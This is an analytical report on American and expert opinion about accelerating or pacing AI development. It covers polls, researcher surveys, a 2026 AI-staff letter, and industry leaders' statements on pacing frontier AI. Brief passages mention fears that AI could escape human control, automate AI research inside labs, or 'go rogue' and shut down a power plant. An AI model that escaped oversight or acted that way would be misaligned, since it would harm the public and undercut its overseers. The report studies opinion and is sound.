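People can quickly change their views on an issue that matters this little to them, especially if the parties take opposite sides. So far, neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. But in Jones's survey, Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, just after Trump's election victory. Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans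 to say AI was moving too fast in YouGov's May poll, and 22 points more likely in AP-NORC's September poll. Comparing two pollsters is risky, but if Republican voters are starting to follow Trump, support for speed could grow well beyond 8 per cent without more people reading Andreessen.

Polls conflict on whether younger or older Americans are more worried about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60. Pew likewise found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. In YouGov's May poll, however, 79 per cent of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 per cent of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute also found that older people were much more concerned. Opt-in panels often struggle to recruit typical young people, which might explain those two results. But Fox News' *Blue-collar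 jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the same pattern among registered voters. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether accelerationists are more likely to persuade younger or older people.

Some of the opposition to AI is more about the electricity and water it uses than about the technology itself. In a Quinnipiac survey that Renbarger describes, 72 per cent of people who opposed data centres gave electricity costs as a reason, and 64 per cent gave water use. Jones asked his respondents to explain their answers and found that mentions of water or electricity became far more common over two years. Cheaper power might reduce this opposition, but it would not reassure people who fear for their jobs or doubt that anyone can control AI.

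Competition with China is the accelerationists' best-known reason for speed, but it persuades fewer people than they might expect. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly under half of adults thought it highly important that the government's approach to AI help America compete with countries like China, while about eight in ten said the same of protecting workers. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare lessons, told Ortutay and Sanders she could not see why China's work on AI should stop Americans from being "more humane about it".

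But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll did not make them choose between staying ahead of China and keeping AI under control. A harder test would be to ask people who want slower development whether they would still want it if China refused to slow down. Some would probably change their answer, as the simplified game between two rival countries suggests they might. A large majority favours slowing down when the question doesn't mention China, but politicians who favour speed will try hard to make China part of the debate.

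## Which accelerationist claims the public accepts

Only a few percent of Americans think AI is moving too slowly, but about a third agree with statements by well-known accelerationists when they aren't told who made them. The best evidence comes from the Institute for Family Studies survey of January 2026, which Michael Toscano and Lyman Stone wrote up. Almost 6,200 people answered it, some in a national sample and the rest in six states that Trump won in 2024: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah.

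### Five statements without names

Pope Leo XIV's call for moral discernment came first, with 60 per cent in agreement. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the industry, came second. He had claimed that AI works against "the working man" and puts a rich elite in power, and 44 per cent agreed. The other three statements favoured AI:

- Sam Altman wrote that AI would speed up science and so greatly improve people's lives. Voters agreed by 38 per cent to 18.
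- David Sacks said that America must help its companies win, clear away red tape and have the most AI infrastructure. Voters agreed by 35 per cent to 21.
- Marc Andreessen wrote that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever made, and that developing and spreading it is a "moral obligation". Voters split, 32 per cent to 31.

On Andreessen's statement, 37 per cent of people took neither side, as did 44 per cent on each of the other two. Toscano and Stone's conclusion that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism is true of Andreessen's version. But five people supported Sacks's statement for every three who opposed it, and his statement is much closer to what accelerationists ask of Congress.

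The institute's researchers took some care to keep its opposition to pre-emption from influencing the results. They hid the speakers' names, shuffled the statements and used a different polling company from their previous survey, though they still chose the statements themselves. They also note that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI, but this is weak evidence of neutrality because angry people are the most likely to leave a comment. Toscano and Stone do not name the polling company or give a margin of error in their text.

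### From a sentence to a policy

People can agree with Andreessen without wanting AI to move faster. In a Fox News poll from the same month, reported by RealClearPolling, 6 per cent of registered voters said AI was moving too slowly. Even if all of them agreed with Andreessen, about four fifths of those who accepted his statement did not think AI should be moving faster.

The gap is just as wide on regulation. In March 2026, YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) asked Americans about 45 industries, showing each person a random 25. For AI, 79 per cent wanted more regulation, including 59 per cent who wanted "much more", and 5 per cent wanted less. Cryptocurrency had the second-highest share wanting "much more", at 44 per cent.

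Sacks's statement combines several ideas, which helps to explain the difference. A voter who wants quicker permits for power stations and stricter tests for chatbots could agree with him while thinking only of the permits. "Red tape" also means rules that serve no purpose, so hardly anyone favours it. People who dislike red tape in general often support a particular rule once someone describes it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most people were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation. Majorities in both parties then supported all five proposals for regulating AI described to them.

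Support for infrastructure also falls when it would be built nearby. In February and March 2026, 21 per cent of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they would support new data centres in their area, and 49 per cent were opposed. By June and July, support had fallen to 14 per cent and opposition had risen to 61 per cent. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a different mix of people is unlikely to explain the change.

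| Accelerationist statement | Agree | A related practical question | Share on the accelerationist side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a moral obligation (Andreessen) | 32% | Is AI moving too slowly? (Fox News, January) | 6% |
| Clear away red tape (Sacks) | 35% | Should AI be less regulated? (YouGov, March) | 5% |
| Have the most AI infrastructure (Sacks, same statement) | 35% | Do you support new data centres in your area? (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 14% |

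Voters also reject Andreessen's view that the law should punish people who misuse AI, not its makers. In the institute's survey, 70 per cent wanted major fines for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 per cent for one whose system went rogue and shut down a power plant, but only 43 per cent would fine a company for giving a student wrong answers.

### Doctrine, hope or politeness

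Few of the people who agreed with Andreessen seem to share his outlook. When the institute also asked voters which word or phrase came nearest to their view of AI, 36 per cent chose "a big threat", 35 per cent "concerning", 21 per cent "intriguing" and only 8 per cent "exciting". So at least three quarters of those who accepted that AI may be civilisation's best creation must have chosen a less enthusiastic description than "exciting".

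In a poll of young voters by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, 55 per cent of conservatives and 28 per cent of liberals endorsed letting AI control most policy decisions, The Washington Times (2025) reported. But when researchers asked adults about specific cases in the survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a job, a loan, parole or a place in the queue for surgery. The difference in age between the two samples is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and some of the young voters who endorsed AI control were probably just being agreeable.

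People who agree out of politeness should agree with everyone, but the pope got almost twice as much support as Andreessen. The institute's respondents could also decline to take a side, and many did.

Hope for medicine and science explains more. The Annenberg centre asked people what effect AI would have over the next ten years in 13 areas of life. For medical research, 57 per cent expected a good effect and 16 per cent a bad one. In all the other areas pessimists outnumbered optimists, including the economy (19 per cent good, 38 per cent bad) and jobs (12 and 58). Altman's statement did best of the three in favour of AI, which fits these results because it was about science.

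The same survey offers less support for Sacks. Only 5 per cent thought AI would have a good effect on US competition with China, and 43 per cent expected a bad one. The question is ambiguous, because a person might expect America to win and still think fiercer competition is bad. Even so, few people seem to connect AI with a national victory. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, about two in ten voters chose developing AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China over developing it carefully.

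Of all the claims accelerationists make, then, the one with clear majority support is that AI will help to cure people.

### Testing candidates

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on whether a politician could lose votes over a position on AI. Each respondent considered either a Democratic or a Republican candidate for Congress in their own district in 2026. The candidate held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

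A computer chose the party and the position at random, so people who saw different candidates were alike on average, and any large difference between their answers must come from what they saw. Each position's score is the share of people who became more likely to vote for the candidate minus the share who became less likely.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting pre-emption had more varied effects. The researchers divided the states into three groups by Trump's share of the 2024 vote. In the 17 states where he did best, Republican candidates who wanted to limit state rules lost support among both Republican and Democratic voters. They did not lose support this way elsewhere, and Republican voters in Democratic states preferred them. Republican voters in Louisiana and Michigan were especially willing to turn against a candidate over pre-emption.

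One possible reason is that Republicans in a Republican state trust their own legislature, while those in California or New York want Washington to overrule theirs. If so, some of the support for pre-emption and some of the opposition has little to do with AI. Pre-emption was a winner with Republicans in Democratic states, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners". But this helps candidates mainly in primaries, since Republicans rarely win general elections in those states.

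Random assignment shows that a candidate's position changed what people said, but as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, it doesn't show that the position would change their votes. On a real ballot the candidate has an opponent, and voters know about much more than one policy. The liability position also had an unfair advantage because it mentioned harm to children, while the pre-emption position left out its best argument, that companies should face one set of rules instead of fifty.

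### Who is more favourable

Men, people with high incomes and Asian Americans are the most favourable to AI, though in most groups pessimists still outnumber optimists. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked how AI would affect society, and respondents personally, over the next 20 years:

| Group | Good for society | Bad for society | Good for me | Bad for me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 16% | 40% | 23% | 31% |
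| Men | 22% | 36% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 11% | 43% | 17% | 33% |
| Aged 18–29 | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Aged 65 and over | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| Upper income | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% |
| Republicans | 19% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Democrats | 14% | 43% | 21% | 33% |
| Asian Americans | 30% | 24% | 41% | 20% |

People with high incomes expect AI to be good for them but bad for society. Both may be true if AI helps lawyers and engineers at the expense of everyone else. Even among Asian Americans, the most hopeful group, about six in ten thought AI was advancing too quickly.

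Views of AI vary with education much as they do with income. According to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, graduates and people in white-collar jobs view AI more favourably than others. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, about one in five college-educated voters was fairly or very worried about losing a job to AI within two years, a smaller share than among voters without a degree.

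Young adults have become less likely to accept the accelerationist claim that AI will create jobs. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect this fell from 14 per cent in 2025 to 5 per cent in 2026. Young adults are also less hopeful than older people about medicine. In the Annenberg survey, 43 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI would help medical research, compared with 63 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

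Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats from 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent between late 2024 and August 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45 to 56.

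The obvious explanation is that Trump returned to office in between and took the industry's side. So far his voters have followed him more in how they feel about AI than in the policies they want. In the same Rutgers survey, 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, only five points fewer than Democrats.

### Libertarians

No published poll appears to report what self-described libertarians think of AI. They would be hard to study because there are few of them. When the polling firm Echelon Insights (2021) sorted voters by their answers to cultural and economic questions, only 6 per cent were liberal on culture and conservative on economics. Most of these people were Democrats, so the category probably includes many who would not call themselves libertarian.

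The closest substitute is a group in the *California AI Compass*, a survey of 1,400 adults in April and May 2025 by the research firm Diffusion and TechEquity, which campaigns for regulation of the technology industry. The researchers used cluster analysis to group people with similar answers, and chose five groups after also trying four and six. They called one group, 14 per cent of the sample, "Market Optimists". Two thirds of this group were men, 72 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI, and they trusted free markets more than the other groups did.

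Even so, 48 per cent of Market Optimists wanted strong laws to make AI safe, and only 37 per cent would rather trust companies. Since Market Optimists were 14 per cent of Californians, about 5 per cent of Californians were both enthusiastic about markets and willing to leave AI companies alone. This figure is rough because it depends on how many groups the respondents were sorted into, but it is close to the 4 per cent in the same survey who thought AI was moving too slowly.

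A larger group, 23 per cent of the sample, was almost as excited about AI but wanted government to regulate it. Californian techno-optimists are therefore more likely to favour regulation than to oppose it.

Some libertarian worries are much more popular than libertarian policies. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, found in January 2026 that 72 per cent of Americans were concerned that governments might use AI laws to criminalise criticism of officials (FIRE, 2026). Someone can share that fear and still want rules against deepfakes or dangerous models, and FIRE argues that the country can have both regulation and free speech.

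### Using AI and approving of it

The Rutgers researchers found that 72 per cent of Americans had tried a major AI tool by August 2026, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily use of AI at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025.

Approval of programs like ChatGPT fell between July 2025 and March 2026. Registered voters initially thought such programs were good for America by 48 per cent to 28 per cent, but were later evenly split at 39 per cent each (Napolitan News Service, 2026). The question was about the kind of AI people know best, so respondents were not just reacting to fictional robots.

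People who use AI think better of it than people who don't. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 9 per cent expected it to be good and 54 per cent bad. This doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because those who already like AI have more reason to use it.

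Heavy users don't want the government to regulate AI less, either. Sixty-three per cent of them thought it had done too little to regulate AI, and 6 per cent thought it had done too much. Non-users were twice as likely to say "too much", perhaps because some of them distrust governments and technology companies equally.

In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI (48 per cent) as adults in general (50 per cent). Daily users were also overconfident. Although 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, they averaged 49 per cent when asked to mark 12 statements about it as accurate or inaccurate, about the same as guessing.

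### Californians

Living close to the AI industry does not seem to have made most Californians accelerationists. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) questioned 1,601 adults in the state in the summer of 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI was important to the nation's economic growth and competitiveness, but 53 per cent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and only 3 per cent strongly disagreed. The statement about safety made it sound as if putting safety first had no drawbacks, so some people probably agreed too easily, just as they did with Sacks's statement.

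Californians doubt that they will benefit from the growth. About two thirds thought large companies would benefit from AI, but only a third thought small ones would, and half expected the local job market to get worse. In a February 2026 poll reported by the Dallas Express, 63 per cent of likely voters in the state thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry, and 8 per cent thought it would add jobs.

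People in the San Francisco Bay Area use AI at work more than other Californians do, but they are no less likely to want AI developers regulated. In the *California AI Compass*, 75 per cent of the area's registered voters supported strong AI laws, compared with 70 per cent of adults across the state.

The same survey tested the argument from competition with China. It asked half the respondents how important it was for America to advance AI, and the other half how important it was to do so "before China does". Mentioning China raised the net score (the share who thought it important minus the share who did not) from 20 to 35 points. The score rose most among the most frightened group, many of whom had never used a chatbot, from −39 to +2. Among Market Optimists, it fell from +77 to +44.

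The change among Market Optimists is probably real, but there were only about 200 of them, so the measured change could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The researchers suggest that a contest between governments puts off people who like AI for its commercial possibilities. If so, the argument that wins accelerationists new supporters may also make their earliest supporters less enthusiastic.

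### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question in 2025. Fifty per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 34 per cent of people in the median country and only 16 per cent in South Korea. But excitement was not widespread either. In Israel, the most enthusiastic country, 29 per cent were more excited than concerned, and in most countries people most often said they felt both equally.

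Pew did not survey China, the country accelerationists mention most. The polling company Ipsos did in 2024, and 83 per cent of its Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 80 per cent of Indonesian and 39 per cent of American respondents. Sacks quoted the Chinese and American figures at Davos.

The real gap is probably smaller. Ipsos surveys people online, and its samples in China, India and Indonesia are more urban, better educated and richer than the population. In America, people with these traits are more favourable to AI. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Pew found that only 14 per cent of adults in India had heard a lot about AI, so many people there were judging something they hardly knew.

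Still, such a large difference is unlikely to come from sampling alone. People in countries that have grown quickly have seen new technology raise living standards within their own lifetimes, and may reasonably expect it to keep doing so. That expectation is techno-optimism, and it becomes accelerationism only if people also want AI to develop faster, which neither Ipsos nor Pew asked about.

Many of these hopeful people also trust the state, unlike techno-libertarians. Pew found that 89 per cent of Indians and 74 per cent of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. In China, a company must pass a government security assessment and register its chatbot before offering it to the public, a stricter rule than any in the United States. The Chinese public is optimistic about AI even with this rule in place, though that doesn't prove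 people like the rule.

Sacks treats the difference between the two countries as a reason for Americans to worry less and regulate less. It could equally mean that people are more hopeful about AI when they believe someone is in control of it. American Republicans fit this second reading. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2026, while Republicans also became more confident in AI itself. But Trump's return to the White House may have caused both changes, in which case Republicans could lose their confidence in AI when he leaves.

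## What technology founders, executives and AI researchers think

Only about a quarter of the founders and chief executives in the largest survey of technology founders' politics liked the idea of a state that provides only defence and policing. Journalists often call Silicon Valley libertarian, so its founders seem a likely group to want fast AI and little government. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra (2019), reports the survey, which covered more than 600 founders and chief executives of American technology companies. Most supported higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, as Democratic donors did, but they were much more conservative on regulation, especially employment law.

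These founders wanted the government to leave companies alone and then redistribute much of their earnings. A techno-libertarian would accept only the lack of regulation. The survey is also out of date, since the founders answered it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A question about regulation probably made them think of taxis and drones then, and nobody asked them how fast AI should be developed.

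Newer evidence about founders is much weaker. Heath's *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* describes an anonymous poll that more than 300 people answered at the Cerebral Valley conference in San Francisco in late 2025. AI founders were the largest group, followed by investors, other people in the industry and some journalists. They guessed that OpenAI's yearly revenue would reach $30 billion by the end of 2026, and the startup they most wanted to bet against was Perplexity, an AI search company. The most common guess for when experts would declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, had arrived was 2030. The questions Heath lists did not cover regulation or how fast AI should go.

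The attendees put Andreessen Horowitz first when asked which venture capital firm's AI investments they envied most. They may admire Andreessen's investing without sharing his philosophy. Heath also noticed that hardly anyone on stage talked about AGI. At the first Cerebral Valley conference, a founder had said that "we're going to be dead" by the time OpenAI released GPT-10. By the third, most speakers wanted to discuss customers. Someone who sells AI software to accountants would like better and cheaper models, but may have no opinion about racing to superintelligence.

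The 300 founders had chosen to attend one conference and then to answer a poll there, so the poll's margin of error can't be calculated. For a random sample of 300 founders, it would be about six points. No published survey appears to have asked founders or investors how fast frontier AI development should go.

The remaining evidence is statements by a few famous investors. Andreessen's firm reissued his defence of the manifesto in January 2026, and David Sacks complained about doomers at Davos the same month. The two men may speak for many others, but investors' interests are more varied than these statements suggest. Anthropic was the private company that Cerebral Valley attendees most wanted to own shares in, and its chief executive called for slower development less than a year later.

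### Hopeful experts who want rules

The Pew Research Center has better evidence on AI experts. In 2024 it surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, and asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions. It published the comparison in April 2025. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed some of the results in an interview with Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast.

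| Pew surveys, 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 47% | 11% |
| Very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Would trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% |
| Worry more that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits and its effect on jobs, but the two groups had almost identical views on regulation. At least 12 per cent of the experts must have both expected AI to be good for the country and worried that the government would do too little to regulate it, and the true share is probably much higher. Techno-optimism was common among these experts, but most did not share the accelerationists' fear of overregulation.

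Some of the gap between experts and the public may come from what each group notices. Nearly 80 per cent of the experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 per cent of adults said they did. Yam pointed out that people don't always know when they are dealing with AI, so the experts' estimate may be more accurate. That doesn't necessarily make them better judges of whether AI is welcome. The experts also disagreed with one another, with 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women expecting AI to be good for the country.

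*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) studied famous people, whereas Pew's experts mostly had technical jobs and no public profile. It covered the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI. A third of them held top executive posts and 11 were billionaires. Three members of the research team read the magazine's interviews and marked each hope and fear. The team then asked 330 Americans for their own hopes and fears on a website it had built, and compared the two groups' responses.

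The public's main fear was that AI would get out of control, and it saw few benefits. The influential people saw many benefits and emphasized regulation, though the academics, younger people and non-billionaires among them were closer to the public. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the calls for regulation were "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but interviews can't establish that motive, and someone who fears losing control of AI might well ask for regulation. The comparison is also uneven, because *Time*'s journalists chose what to ask and whom to include, while members of the public answered a standard set of questions. The study is of modest use here, as evidence that in 2023, before most of the political fighting over AI, prominent people in the field talked about regulation as something they wanted.

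### What researchers say about speed

The best evidence of support for acceleration comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Grace's team asked some of them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected every project equally. About 38 per cent chose faster progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 35 per cent slower progress.

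This is very different from any poll of the public. In the AIMS survey the same year, only 2.5 per cent of Americans said AI development was too slow. But most of the researchers who wanted faster development chose "somewhat faster". About 16 per cent chose "much faster", the answer closest to accelerationism as Andreessen and Verdon understand it. Grace may be right that few people call themselves e/acc, but many researchers in her survey shared the movement's main preference for faster AI development.

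Only about 15 per cent of the people Grace and her colleagues invited took part. They checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others and found little difference between most of them. This makes bias in characteristics such as country and seniority less of a concern, but they could not check whether people who never replied held different opinions.

Other researchers criticised the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the survey's figures on extinction, but weaker reasons to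 distrust its figures on how fast AI should develop, because questions that made people think about disaster would, if anything, have reduced the number who wanted faster development.

A 2025 survey of 475 people, mostly members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, helps to explain why so many researchers were relaxed about the future of their field. The Decoder reports that 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Yet 82 per cent thought that if a private company developed AGI, the public should control it, a view sharply at odds with libertarianism. Researchers who opposed a pause apparently wanted to protect their freedom to do research, not a company's right to own the result.

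In the same survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that simply scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who think human-level AI is far off have little reason to stop their work because of it.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and found that existential risk was not the respondents' main worry, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, Tech Brew (2025) reported. The London team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of opinion in the field. This applies to both headlines about doom and manifestos about abundance, since a small number of people produce them.

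*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, about 35 per cent had wanted slower progress. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Grace had asked about AI progress as a whole, while "frontier AI" covers only the most capable systems. A researcher who works on weather forecasting could support slowing OpenAI and still want her own field to move faster.

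A bare majority in a survey of this kind also depends on who replies. Suppose 45 per cent of all researchers favoured slowing down and were one and a half times as likely to respond as their colleagues. They would then make up 55 per cent of the respondents:

(0.45 × 1.5) / (0.45 × 1.5 + 0.55) = 0.55

Turning a third into a majority would take a much larger difference in response, so researchers have probably become more cautious since 2023. They also had more reason for caution, since AI companies now said they might be close to automating AI research. The newsletter The Attack Surface described interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, 20 of whom ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

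### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the speed of the most advanced AI research.

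The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines, a smaller laboratory. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan before joining OpenAI, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By August the number of signatures had grown to 1,224.

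Stan also stresses that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models only weeks before. Vague wording attracts more signatures, and people signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said survival depended on slowing it. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, said US support was vital for "the liberties of the free world". Someone who wants fast AI development but also wants a reliable way to slow it could have signed too.

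The list of names says little about how common these views are inside the companies. A copy saved on the day of publication by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the numbers by employer:

| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Nearly half of the signatories worked for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start a company more concerned with safety. About one in a thousand Google employees signed, although most people at Google don't work on frontier models. Not all of the signatories are researchers, as the list includes a recruiter and a salesman.

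The signatures show that at least 1,134 people supported the letter's view, which is a large number in such a small profession. We can't tell from them how many people opposed it, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or agreed and kept quiet, and there was no rival letter for employees who wanted to go faster.

Signing was also easier at Anthropic and OpenAI, where employees were agreeing with their own management. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. The 62 signatures from Meta may be stronger evidence of personal conviction, because Meta's chief executive later opposed a coordinated slowdown.

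### The dispute of September 2026

Leaders of the largest laboratories had been moving towards this position for months. At Davos in January, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In June, Anthropic said the world should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

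The argument became public in early September. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July letter, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of him.

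That weekend Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) calls his plan the most detailed of those on offer. Its main steps are:

- Leading companies would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops.
- The companies would coordinate with each other, with help from the US government and other democracies.
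- Democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic and OpenAI both committed themselves to admitting the evaluators. Amodei accepted that the rest would be difficult, especially with China.

Sam Altman, who once posted "You cannot out-accelerate me", also supported pacing, but said that it didn't mean stopping. He expected AI to keep advancing rapidly, but "slower than it otherwise could be". He wrote that safety checks would be worth their significant costs. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which contradicts the Trump administration's main argument for speed.

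Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News says some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not keep AI safe by themselves.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than Zuckerberg. On 18 September, in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), he said the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can". He also put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero.

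Huang had been more cautious shortly before. When Trump telephoned him while he was on stage at a conference and called fear of AI a hoax, Huang did not repeat the word and said only that apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science, and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that this was close to what supporters of pacing wanted.

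Huang could reconcile some of his remarks by arguing that companies should develop quickly but release carefully, since he also told CBS that the industry would never ship a product before it was ready. But the people who signed the July letter were mostly worried that AI systems could take over AI research inside a laboratory. That could happen before a release, so releasing products carefully would not prevent it.

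Some researchers' estimates are as extreme as Huang's, but in the opposite direction. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

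None of these figures comes from a calculation that others can check, but they largely determine whether a person thinks a year's delay is worth the lives lost.

### A limit, and how to measure it

Companies that wanted to slow AI development together would have to agree on how to decide when to do so. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would promote international methods of measuring what AI can do and deciding when its development should slow or stop, ABC News reported. He accepted that AI models might then improve more slowly, an outcome that accelerationists oppose.

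One possible measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

- N is the number of words, or parts of words, in the test text.
- p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next.

A model that always gave the right word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. The measure is attractive because it takes little computation, applies to any language model, and has fallen fairly steadily as developers have used more computing power.

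But a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at guessing the next word of a novel. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models this way. It could even make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without harming its useful skills.

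Perplexity is also a poor guide to how AI compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that quite small models already beat people at this task, years before any model could do most office work. Negotiators would probably need several tests, including long practical tasks, and would have to keep some secret so that companies could not train for them.

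Amodei and Altman both accept that AI labs should sometimes go slower than they could. Four years earlier, hardly anyone running a leading AI company would have said so.

### Beliefs and interests

Beliefs about risk explain some of the disagreement. Amodei thinks AI could soon escape human control and wants to slow down, while Huang sees no danger of catastrophe this decade and wants to speed up. But expecting powerful AI doesn't by itself make people cautious. In the London survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable tended to favour speed, whereas many of the July signatories expected powerful AI soon and wanted to slow its development. The two groups seem to disagree more about whether developers can control such systems than about whether the systems are coming.

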